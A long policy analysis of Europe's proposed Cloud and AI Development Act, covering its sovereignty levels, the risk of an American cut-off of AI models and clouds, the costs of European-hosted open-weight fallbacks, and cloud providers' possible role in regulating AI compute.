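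The annex requires providers to have "prevented" foreign access and interruption. A strict reading would rule out any provider whose American parent could obtain the data, because an American court could order the parent to do so. It would also be hard to argue that ordinary inference passes, since the text is readable in the host's memory. Under a lenient reading, a separate European subsidiary, local staff and encryption might be enough. The Commission argues in the proposal that the "sovereign" versions foreign providers have launched so far do not solve the problem of foreign law, but it leaves auditors to decide whether such a version can reach level 2.

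The software safeguards at levels 2 and 3 are more concrete. The provider must keep a full list of its software components and block any remote feature, including an update, that could seriously disrupt the service. Foreign components that matter for security must undergo source-code audits. The provider also needs a plan for replacing foreign software if the supplier fails or its government restricts it.

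Level 3 bars foreign control but allows an exception for approved countries. The United States would currently find it hard to meet the conditions for approval. An approved country must not be able to force a provider to interrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions, and must have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The order against Fable 5 was such a measure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers For Software*.

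The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so even a level 4 service could run on Nvidia chips, but they don't exempt the software that operates those chips. Level 4 bars components whose maintenance or technical direction a foreign company controls, and Nvidia writes the drivers and most of the programming tools for its chips. If auditors apply this rule literally, hardly any large model could run at level 4 today, because AMD and Google also control the basic software for their chips. The Commission may not have intended this result.

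### Who would decide, and what buyers would have to do

Under the European Commission's proposal, the member state would choose the hospital's level. Each member state would have to identify the public services that help preserve public order, in defence, policing and justice and in sectors such as health, energy and transport. It would then assign each service level 2, 3 or 4, after considering how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state read the data or the service stopped. Member states would repeat the exercise every two years, and the Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate.

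Public bodies outside these activities would have to use at least a level 1 service. If France decided that a public hospital's record-keeping and letters matter for public order, the hospital could buy only from providers recognised at the level France had chosen, and would have at most 12 months to move.

A cloud service recognised in one member state counts at the same level throughout the EU. The provider applies in the member state where it has its main establishment, and the authority there has 60 days to assess the evidence. Authorities in other member states then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining disputes. An auditor reviews services at levels 2 to 4 every year.

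A buyer could depart from these rules if no recognised service offers a reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The Commission does not define "disproportionate". Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that another recent Commission proposal presumed an extra cost of more than 25% to be disproportionate. Because CADA sets no such threshold, the law firm expects competitors to challenge buyers who use the cost exemption.

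Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would also have to give bidders some credit for contributing to Europe's technology industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%, and the credit must not decide the contract. It might make the difference between two close bids, but it would not be enough for a bid that is much worse or more expensive to win.

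Private companies have no such duties for now. A private hospital could carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, and the Commission expects regulated industries to copy public buyers. The Commission would be able to require assessments and protective measures from private operators in highly critical sectors, such as banks and energy companies, by adopting a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within two months, which can be extended by three months.

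The Commission estimates that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would fall under level 1, the lowest, and only 1% of public services under level 4, though these figures have reached the public mainly through commentators. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) gives a figure of 10% of use cases for the highest levels, which exclude foreign providers. If these percentages all measure the same thing, about 20% would fall under level 2 and 9% under level 3.

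### How the levels treat a model behind an API

CADA only partly covers AI models that customers reach over a network. In the introduction to the legal text, the European Commission explains that a "cloud computing service" includes on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts, but not the system itself or its underlying model.

In the hospital's case, an auditor would examine Amazon Bedrock but not Claude. The audit would cover where the servers are, who runs them and what happens to the prompts. It would not cover who trained the model or what its developer taught it to refuse. A French host could therefore reach level 3 while serving a model from OpenAI or a Chinese developer.

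This is partly sensible, because few European buyers could get a frontier model if it had to be European. But it leaves out what happened to Fable 5 in June, when the order went to the developer rather than the host. The level 2 ban on foreign interruption might apply there, because a hospital that loses its model has lost the service it pays for. But an auditor could argue that the service continued and that only the excluded part, the model, stopped.

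The developer's status is just as unclear. The European Commission defines a subcontractor at level 2 as a third party that contracts directly with the provider and helps deliver the service. If a developer that licenses a model to a host fits that definition, its staff and equipment involved in the service must be in the EU. Anthropic could hardly meet that condition for the engineers who maintain Claude's inference software. The exclusion of models suggests that the Commission did not mean to require this, but the final law would need to make that explicit.

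The location rules would affect the hospital more immediately. Claude Opus 5 with EU routing would probably satisfy the data criterion of level 1. Fable 5.1 with worldwide routing would not, unless the hospital explicitly required such routing. At level 2, even an explicit requirement would not be enough, because data generated by using the service may not leave the EU "in any case", and a finished letter is presumably such data. The hospital could therefore not use Fable 5.1, the strongest Claude model on Bedrock in Paris, until Amazon offered it with European routing.

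### Five offers and an American cut-off

If the US government barred American companies from supplying Europe with cloud services, software updates, support or new models, what would a customer still have a month later? The answers below are based on the companies' descriptions of their services, and no government has tested them. The levels are estimates because nobody can apply for recognition yet.

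| Offer | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who supplies updates | After a month | Highest plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's German companies, with staff in the EU | Amazon | Everything or nothing, depending on whether the German managers obey | 2, if auditors are lenient |
| S3NS; Bleu | Thales, with Google as a minority shareholder; Orange and Capgemini | The French companies | Google; Microsoft | Most services, without new security fixes | 3 |
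| OpenAI for Germany | SAP | Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary | Microsoft and OpenAI | Installed models, if they need no outside permission | 3, if OpenAI does not count as a subcontractor |
| Air-gapped Google system | The customer or a contractor owns or leases the machines; Google owns the software | The customer, a contractor or Google | Google | Nearly everything, as long as the licences allow it | 3 if a European company runs it, otherwise 2 |
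| Open-weight model at a European host | The host | The host | Mostly open-source projects, and Nvidia for the chips' software | Nearly everything | 3, or 4 if the rule on chip software is relaxed |

**Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud** opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own systems for accounts, permissions and billing, so a fault like the one in Virginia should not affect it. According to Amazon, it can keep running indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the company, and its European staff have a copy of the source code they need to maintain it. These are advantages over an ordinary AWS region in Paris.

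The weak point is Amazon's ownership. An American order would go to the parent company, which could tell its German managers to shut the service down or stop serving certain customers. German law might forbid them to comply, which is partly why Amazon chose EU citizens for these posts. But they would then be defying the owner that appoints them, and nobody knows how that would end. Even if the service is technically able to survive a cut-off, the company might not let it keep running.

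**S3NS and Bleu** reverse this arrangement by putting American technology under French management. Google has no remote access to the S3NS service, and S3NS inspects Google's updates before installing them. An American order could stop the updates but not switch off the machines.

But a month without updates is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers can now exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has acknowledged that SecNumCloud does not remove this dependence on foreign suppliers. Auditors may also examine Google's influence over S3NS, which has no product without Google's licence. The annex directs them to look for power over strategic decisions through "commercial links" as well as shares.

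**OpenAI for Germany**, which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 with a planned start in 2026, has the longest chain of suppliers. It is meant to offer German civil servants OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in German data centres. SAP and the operators are German, but Microsoft and OpenAI, both American, would have to supply new versions. Whether the installed models would keep working after a cut-off depends on details that a buyer should ask about, such as whether the weights are stored in Germany and whether any of the software regularly connects to Microsoft or OpenAI.

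**An air-gapped Google system** would be the least affected by a cut-off in the first month. Missing security fixes matter less on a network that outsiders can't reach, and Germany's armed forces would still have the version of Gemini they had installed. The lack of newer models and spare parts would cause problems later. The system is also a poor fit for CADA, because if an army runs it itself, there may be no cloud service to certify.

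**An open-weight model at a European host** is the only one of the five in which no American company controls the model, the operation or most of the software. A French host such as Scaleway could keep serving a Mistral model as long as its chips lasted, and a German ministry could move the same weights to another host. The hospital would have to do without Claude, and its dependence on Nvidia would become a problem once the chips needed replacing or their software needed fixing.

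The month-long test ranks systems differently from the levels. The air-gapped system would survive a cut-off at least as well as S3NS, although Google might have to certify it at level 2 if Google operated it. The levels also measure protection against foreign access to data, and a provider can rank higher for having a European owner even when it relies on American updates. A buyer who mainly fears a cut-off should therefore ask for a demonstration with the outside connections unplugged, whatever level the system is certified at.

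### Too weak or too strict?

Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion 2026) that the proposal is too weak and more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. About 70% of public-sector activities fall below the public-order threshold and so would never undergo the risk assessment. American hyperscalers could serve all of these activities and might also reach level 2. The Commission could later open level 3 to American companies by approving the United States, and Irion and Warso fear that the Commission would face geopolitical pressure to do so.

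They also worry that level 1 would become a maximum instead of a minimum. A city that wanted a European host for its ordinary office work might no longer be able to require one. Irion told her university that the law could prevent public bodies from consciously choosing a European alternative.

That goes further than the text. A level 3 service also satisfies level 1, so a city could buy one if it made the best bid. But the proposal neither forbids nor clearly permits the city to demand level 3, which would exclude American bidders. A losing bidder would argue that the member state had already decided that the activity didn't need such protection. Adding a sentence to the proposal that allows public bodies to ask for more than the minimum would remove the doubt.

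Warso and Irion would go further and drop the public-order threshold, or at least define it broadly. But the threshold has a legal purpose. The EU has promised other members of a World Trade Organization agreement access to its public contracts, and the agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. A rule that kept American companies out of ordinary office software would be much harder to defend under that exception than one limited to defence or health records.

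The researchers have a stronger case on data. The ban on training AI systems covers "data generated by using" the service, which may not include the records a customer puts in, and the ban applies only to foreign-operated systems. The European Commission asks auditors to look for contract clauses that limit the use of data to delivering the service, but this request is part of an indicative list of evidence, and a provider could argue that the list can't add to the criteria. A hospital would want the criteria to explicitly ban training on the records it puts in.

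The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, considers the top levels too strict. Its paper *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* accepts the goal of reducing dependence and welcomes the focus on risk and on public buyers. But it argues that levels 3 and 4 confuse sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains, and that such insulation is not realistically possible for frontier models and advanced chips. In an earlier brief, ICLE recommended that Europe concentrate on faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets, and strengthen its position within the Western technology system.

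CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, also says the proposal would narrow buyers' choice. According to the European Parliament briefing, several organisations, most of them non-EU, call it discriminatory.

ICLE is right that Europe can't soon insulate itself from American chips and models, but the Commission mostly isn't trying to. It left hardware and models out of the criteria, and it expects only a tenth of public uses to need the top two levels. A ministry that needs a frontier model and finds no reasonable substitute at its level could use the exemption. ICLE's criticism is strongest against level 4, where the rule on foreign-controlled software could exclude practically all current AI hardware.

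The same exemption supports Warso and Irion's fear. If no recognised host can offer a frontier model, every ministry that wants one has a reason to keep buying from an American cloud. Buyers are not allowed to write a tender so narrow that only one product fits, but a cyber-defence team might legitimately require a model that performs as well as the best ones. Buyers could then still choose from a wide range of clouds, including American ones, and the dependence would continue.

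European cloud companies mostly want stricter tests of who controls a provider. In March 2026 a group of them, acting through the trade association CISPE, asked the Commission for safeguards against "sovereignty washing", meaning the sale of cloud services as sovereign when they leave customers as dependent as ordinary ones do. According to Underside (2026), they wanted effective control over governance, operational independence, guarantees on where data stay and openness about non-EU dependencies. These companies would gain customers if the law excluded their largest competitors, but their concern about control may still be valid. The Brandenburg case suggests that ownership decides who can give a provider's managers orders.

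Ownership is still an incomplete test. S3NS would pass it while still depending on Google. OVHcloud would also pass, despite the Canadian court order for its data. The Commission partly addresses that case by requiring providers at levels 2 to 4 to separate a European parent effectively from its foreign subsidiaries. European owners can also sell their companies. A provider would have to report such a sale, and the authority could withdraw the provider's recognition, but its customers would then have to move.

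Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, takes a middle position in its paper *Cloud AI Development Act*. It supports the four levels and wants criteria that outsiders can verify, but also wants room for trusted foreign partners.

### The state of negotiations

The European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft report on 11 November 2026. They kept the four levels but warned of sovereignty washing and "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They want common EU standards and accredited auditors, so that the label means the same thing in every member state.

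It is reasonable to worry about label shopping, because under the Commission's proposal a provider assesses itself at level 1 and chooses and pays its auditor at the higher levels. The proposal bars auditors' fees from depending on the result and lets other member states object to a recognition. But more precise criteria would help more than stricter auditors, because the wording of level 2 leaves so much to judgement that two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same American subsidiary.

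The draft report is not yet the Parliament's position, and the Parliament must still agree on a text with the member states. The Commission aims to have the law adopted in late 2027. The law would apply a year after it entered into force, and member states would have to finish their first risk assessments by about then. The hospital would then have up to 12 months to move, so it might not have to change hosts until late 2029.

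The levels could change before then and afterwards. The Commission would review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them by delegated act. It could tighten the levels as European services improve, or loosen them under pressure from Washington. Warso and Irion want an independent board of national authorities to take over coordinating the system. They also want a public consultation before the Commission approves any foreign country for level 3, and a published assessment of how that country meets each condition.

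## What independence from American clouds costs, and whether it is worth it

The hospital would have to pay for whatever level of protection France chose for it under CADA. Measures for independence can range from a few hours of staff time to tens of billions of euros. The cheapest protect against losses that take effect within hours, such as the withdrawal of a model. The most expensive, such as making chips domestically, protect against losses that would take years to do harm, because installed chips keep working when a government stops the sale of new ones.

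### A second model, tested in advance

The cheapest measure is to keep a second model ready and know how well it does the job. The hospital could write 500 typical requests about invented patients, run them through that model every few months, and have doctors grade the letters. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives prices of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens for the French developer's newest large model. If each request uses 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, running all 500 costs less than $3, far less than the doctors' time.

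The security company Hacktron compares open-weight and closed models because closed ones may fall under export controls or acquire hidden filters. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini kept Hacktron's own software fixed, swapped in eight models one at a time, and checked which of 15 known security flaws each could find. The open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

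A second model protects the hospital if a developer withdraws the first one, as Anthropic had to in June. But if both run on Amazon's machines, losing its Amazon account would cut the hospital off from both. An open-weight model is the safest fallback because the hospital can move it to another host. However, Britain's AI Security Institute stresses that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

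### How far behind the fallback would be

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its general index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag separately for each open model, counting the days from when a closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were published. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and 175 days for Ergo, which Amazon released this month. Most others were two to six months behind. After release, the lag grows until the next open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had reached 93 days.

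Such figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap is also wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

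Mistral is further behind than the Chinese developers. Its Large 4 model scored 38 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, up to 46. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on a slightly earlier version of the index. But on one cybersecurity test, Large 4 scored 82%, higher than every other model in the comparison.

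The best open models are also too big for most users to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, or more for a busy service. A Mozilla report found that the best open model for a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate this problem.

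Open models' lag of several months behind closed ones hardly matters for a letter to a family doctor. The hospital was content with the closed models it had in early 2026, and today's open models match those on many tasks.

### Chinese models as a refuge

Most of the best open-weight models available to Europeans who want protection from Washington come from China, and the American and Chinese governments have both begun to interfere with them. In late July the White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Such a ban would force Amazon to drop these models from Bedrock, but a French host with no American business could keep running them unless the sanctions also applied to it.

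In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running restricted models abroad, but not using them through an app or API. It exempts technology that is already public, and open releases would get simpler licences. The hospital could therefore keep any Chinese model it had already downloaded, but might wait longer for the next one or never get it. It could still use Chinese models through an API, but that would mean sending patient data to servers in China, which a hospital would particularly want to avoid.

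Developers are tightening their terms as well. @IT reports that Moonshot made its licence stricter with Kimi K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. A downloaded model is a good fallback for a year or two, but a long-term plan based on downloaded models depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away their best ones.

### What a European host costs

The next step is to run an open-weight model every day at a host that is not subject to US government orders. This adds less to hosting costs than one would expect from the political argument. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites calculations by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds from Platinum down to Not Recommended. At the same rent per chip, training a model costs about 15% more on a Silver-rated cloud than on a Gold-rated one, because failures, slow storage and debugging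 waste more time. For inference, the difference is under 1%.

Training on hyperscalers also wastes time and costs about 10% more than on a Gold-rated cloud. A developer that moved from a hyperscaler to a Silver-rated European host would pay only about 4.5% more (1.15 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.045). The French host Scaleway has a Silver rating, as do Amazon and Google. The Dutch company Nebius, which split from Russia's Yandex in 2024, is rated Gold, but OVHcloud is rated Not Recommended.

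These percentages assume equal rents, which a small host may be unable to offer. Chips are also scarce. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and large AI developers had already booked most new capacity. Barczentewicz, who opposes European-only rules, accepts that they would cost little for smaller open-weight models. The main drawback is that European hosts can't offer Claude, GPT or Gemini.

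### API fees against a tax agency's own machines

Suppose a tax agency drafts 400,000 letters a month, each as long as the hospital's. That comes to 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. Through Mistral's API, Large 4 would cost:

1,000 × $1.36 + 200 × $4.18 = $2,196 a month

To run the model itself, the agency needs enough memory for about 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte each they fill 1.05 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 14 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. At the rent from March:

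16 chips × $2.35 × 730 hours = $27,448 a month

Self-hosting costs the agency 12.5 times as much as the API. It would break even at 5 million letters a month, if 16 chips could generate that many. Three engineers at $100,000 a year each (an invented salary) would add $25,000 a month and raise the break-even point to about 9.6 million letters.

The break-even point depends heavily on the API price. Tom's Hardware reports that Mistral launched Large 4 at a 50% discount. If IO+'s figures include that discount, the full price is twice as high and the agency would break even at half as many letters. If the agency would otherwise use a closed model at three times Mistral's price, renting the chips would pay off at about 1.7 million letters a month, not counting the engineers' salaries.

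Self-hosting is expensive here mainly because the agency pays for its chips even when they sit idle at night and at weekends, when no letters are being written. Idle chips are a common problem. The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026) cites industry studies that found average use of only 5% on one common type of system for sharing chips. The agency is also responsible for security, updates and legal compliance, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out.

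A European host that runs one open-weight model for many customers and charges by the token avoids most of this waste. This is the sensible way for all but the largest agencies to buy independence. A host would need Mistral's permission to offer Large 4 this way, because the licence lets users run the model themselves but not sell access to it.

### Public computing and Gaia-X

Hosts can offer such services only if they have chips, and European governments are paying for some. The EU has 19 AI factories, public computing centres mostly for researchers and smaller companies. It also plans up to five gigafactories for €20 billion, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private sites are smaller than the planned gigafactories. Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud in Munich has 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Mistral has announced a site near Paris with 13,800.

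One American campus is much larger than any of these. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigafactory would draw 200 megawatts, so all five would together roughly equal Colossus 2. European spending on sovereign clouds should reach $12.6 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web, while Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are investing about $725 billion. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the American companies build all over the world, but Europe clearly can't win by trying to match their number of chips.

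Public computing capacity doesn't need to match that of the American clouds to keep essential services running. Inference for hospitals and ministries takes far less computing than training frontier models and serving them to customers worldwide. Public capacity would be most useful in a crisis that drove thousands of customers off American clouds at once. But the gigafactories are meant mainly for training, so governments would have to reserve some of the chips for emergencies.

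Saari and Wu recommend investing in electricity and grid connections before chips, because these stay useful even if demand for AI falls. They also recommend buying chips slightly behind the newest generation, because those are much cheaper. European public money doesn't always support European hosts. Saari and Wu describe how the European Investment Bank helped finance a hyperscaler's data centre in Italy.

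Gaia-X is a reason for caution about what public projects can achieve. Germany and France launched it in 2020 as an alternative to the hyperscalers. It produced common rules and labels, and influenced data-sharing projects between companies, such as Catena-X in the car industry. It did not produce a cloud that the hospital could rent, and European providers' market share stayed at about 15%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft became members, and Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at their influence. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) welcome Gaia-X's shift from cloud services to pools of shared data, which is useful but means giving up the original aim of providing an alternative to the hyperscalers.

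### A developer and chips of one's own

A European host can't protect its customers from a shortage of good models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and Washington restricted Claude and GPT, Europe would have only the models its own companies could train. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 3,800 Nvidia chips. It plans to invest €1 billion in 2026 and has separately committed €1.2 billion to a data centre in Sweden. By comparison, Anthropic owes its three main clouds at least $278.5 billion over about ten years.

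Mistral has done a lot with that budget, but will probably stay behind unless it gets much more money or finds cheaper methods. A domestic developer may also choose foreign machines, as DeepL did, or stop publishing its weights. Proponents of EuroStack, a plan for shared European technology, want about €300 billion over ten years.

Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. Nvidia supplies roughly 85% of Europe's AI chips and has most of them made by TSMC in Taiwan. Nearly all leading AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, now depend on the same family of TSMC production lines. Barczentewicz cites SemiAnalysis's forecast that AI will account for 86% of those lines' output in 2027. Spending more would not quickly produce more chips, because TSMC first has to build cleanrooms, which takes years. The fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from Samsung and SK Hynix in South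 Korea and Micron in the United States.

Several countries are trying to develop their own chip industries. SiPearl in France designs processors, and Rapidus in Japan is building a factory for advanced chips. But even Taiwan's chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe could use ASML's position as leverage in a dispute, although ASML relies on American parts and has had to follow American export rules.

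| Measure | Rough cost | Protects against | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested second model | Staff time and a few dollars per test | Loss of one model | The cloud, if both models share it |
| Open weights at a European host | Little extra for hosting, but a weaker model | Orders to American developers and clouds; most American data demands | New weights, often Chinese; Nvidia |
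| Public computing capacity | About €4 billion per gigafactory | A shortage of machines in a crisis | Nvidia designs, Taiwanese manufacture |
| Domestic frontier developer | Billions of euros a year | Loss of foreign models, including future ones | The same chips |
| Domestic chips | Tens of billions of euros and many years | An embargo on new chips | Foreign memory, machines and minerals |

### India, the Emirates and Britain

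Other countries have chosen different layers to control. India concentrates on government-run systems, such as its digital identity and payment networks, and wants AI services built on them. Its IndiaAI Mission pays for shared computing and training data, and the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model. According to Semafor, years of low investment in computing, scarce venture capital and a late start on models are holding India back. Sarvam processes Indians' voices on Indian servers, but like its peers elsewhere, it still depends on foreign technology.

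The United Arab Emirates has sought large computing capacity by hosting American companies. Under a 2024 deal, the Emirati company G42 owns the data centres and Microsoft runs the cloud in them, subject to an agreement between the Emirati and American governments. Tanner and colleagues point out that this gives the country the capacity but leaves many decisions on security and compliance to an American company. The Emirates also publish their own open-weight models, Falcon and the Arabic-language Jais.

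Britain invests in expertise, with up to £500 million set aside for a Sovereign AI Unit and an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models before release. This has earned it early access and influence over safety standards, but not a guaranteed supply. Britain got no exemption from the June order, and OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenAI's decision a sharp blow to Britain's ambitions.

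The American government would like such countries to buy American technology. Its American AI Exports Program offers allies the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications. A White House official who helped write the policy described it as a response to Huawei, the Chinese company that sells complete telephone networks abroad. Tanner and colleagues think most countries don't need the whole package and couldn't absorb it, and they advise the government to sell the parts separately.

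Buyers have another reason to get chips, cloud and models separately. Meinhardt and colleagues studied the "sovereign" offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that these often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. For example, a country with Nvidia's full package would have to rewrite a lot of software to switch to AMD. If chips, cloud and model all come from American companies, one government can interfere with all three. A country that takes only the chips can at least run any model on them.

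### Autonomy or managed interdependence

The case for autonomy runs like this:

1. Some public functions are essential, so an interruption causes serious harm within hours or days.
2. A foreign government can order an American model or cloud service withdrawn, and has done so with a model.
3. The customer could not replace the service in time or get a court to restore it.
4. A state should not let an essential function rest on something that another state can take away.
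5. Essential functions must therefore not rest on revocable foreign services.

Tanner and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, and Meinhardt and colleagues, from Stanford University, reason differently:

1. AI needs minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, models and skilled people.
2. A few companies or countries control several of these, and no country can replace them all within a realistic time.
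3. Trying to do so wastes money and leaves users with worse tools.
4. Countries can reduce the risk by using several suppliers, insisting on systems they can move, and forming alliances.
5. They should therefore manage their dependence instead of trying to end it.

American technology companies help fund all three institutions, which disclose this and say it doesn't affect their findings. The conclusion suits those companies, but the facts about chips in the second premise are hard to dispute.

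The third premise of the autonomy argument is the weakest, because a customer can make it false. A hospital can use a revocable service every day as long as it could keep operating if the service were withdrawn. The argument therefore supports a tested fallback more strongly than a ban on foreign services.

The interdependence argument is also incomplete, because although complete independence is impossible, partial independence may be enough. An American order could stop Claude in an evening, but a European host would keep running for years under a chip embargo because nobody in Washington can switch off the chips it already has. That protection matters much more than the fact that the chips came from Taiwan.

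A hospital can lose the model that writes its letters without much danger, since doctors can write them themselves, but it can't safely lose its patient records, passwords or prescriptions. The autonomy argument therefore applies to those systems, which need a working copy outside the American cloud. With that copy in place, both sides could accept the hospital using Claude for letters and keeping an open-weight model ready at a European host.

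**A tax office** can usually manage a week without AI, except around filing deadlines. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on AI, a cut-off would cost it $10 million, and an open-weight model at a European host would do the job equally well for 1% more. The extra $10,000 a year would be worth paying if the chance of a cut-off in any given year were above 0.1%.

But using a weaker model could cost much more than the hosting. Barczentewicz cites an estimate that frontier models produce gains worth five to ten times their price. If the tax office gained $5 million a year and the European model delivered a tenth less, the loss would be $500,000. Only a cut-off risk above 5% a year would justify that loss, and a tested fallback would raise the threshold by reducing the potential damage. The European model is a good bargain for simple letters but may not be for complex fraud investigations.

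This calculation leaves out confidentiality, which a fallback does not protect. As long as the tax office uses an American cloud, American authorities may be able to demand its data. Because that data covers every citizen's income, this risk is a better reason to choose a European host than the fear of a cut-off.

**An army** has the strongest need for independence and is least able to accept its drawbacks. It must be able to fight when an ally disagrees with the war, so it needs models on its own machines, along with spare parts and staff to maintain them. But an opponent may have the best models available, and a lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity could be dangerous. Poland decided that no European supplier could match Palantir's Maven. If that is right, refusing American software would also make Poland less secure. An army may have to use both American systems and its own, and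 train with the American ones switched off.

### Where the two sides disagree

Few people on either side of the debate want a country to make everything itself. EuroStack's proponents ask for shared infrastructure rather than a complete European stack, and Meinhardt and colleagues support building domestic capacity where it is critical. Tanner and colleagues suggest that governments ask four questions about each layer: whether losing it would stop the other layers from working, whether policy could improve matters within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether contracts or design could reduce the risk. European hosting of open-weight models does well on all four, but leading-edge chips fail the second because policy could not improve matters that quickly.

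The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the United States. Managing a dependence requires some influence over the other side, and Britain's alliance and early access to the models did not spare it in June. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. Their approach works well against price increases, outages and a supplier's change of strategy, but it works against a determined American government only if the alternatives are already running.

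The two sides also disagree about whether to accept worse services now to get better European ones later. European hosts need customers to keep their chips in use, but customers won't come until the services are good. Supporters of autonomy want public buyers to provide the early demand, and regard the extra cost as an investment. Critics expect half-empty data centres with ageing chips, with some reason given the experience of Gaia-X. Pooling European demand on a shared platform, as Saari and Wu propose, would be a cheaper experiment than building another gigafactory.

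## Cloud providers as a point of control over AI

Some researchers see an advantage in the present concentration of cloud providers. A regulator that wants to know who is training a powerful model, or to stop one from running, has only a few companies to approach. If Europe moved its AI use to many smaller hosts, governments would have more companies to supervise.

### What clouds could do for regulators

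Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks check their customers' identities and airlines refuse to board certain passengers. Providers would have four jobs:

1. Secure the machines, so that nobody steals weights or shuts down services that many people rely on.
2. Keep records of who uses how much computing power.
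3. Verify who customers are and whether what they report about their models is true.
4. Enforce the rules, for example by refusing chips to a developer that lacks a required licence.

Cloud providers would keep records on developers that rent thousands of chips, not on customers such as hospitals that use a finished model. Amazon, for example, would keep records on Anthropic when Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's machines.

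A provider already has much of the information it would need. Its bills show who pays, for how many chips, for how long and in which data centre. Basic technical data probably also show whether the chips are training a model or answering requests. The provider can then estimate the size of a training run:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used

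If a developer rented 20,000 H100s for 100 days and ran them at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the run would total about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the threshold of 10²⁶ above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report runs. If the developer continued the run for another 100 days at a second host, the total would pass the threshold, but neither host could tell from its own records. A regulator could easily combine the records of three hosts but not those of a hundred, which is the best practical reason to prefer few hosts.

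Billing records don't show what a model is for. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't tell what data a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. To the provider, training a model to design medicines could look just like training one to design poisons. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

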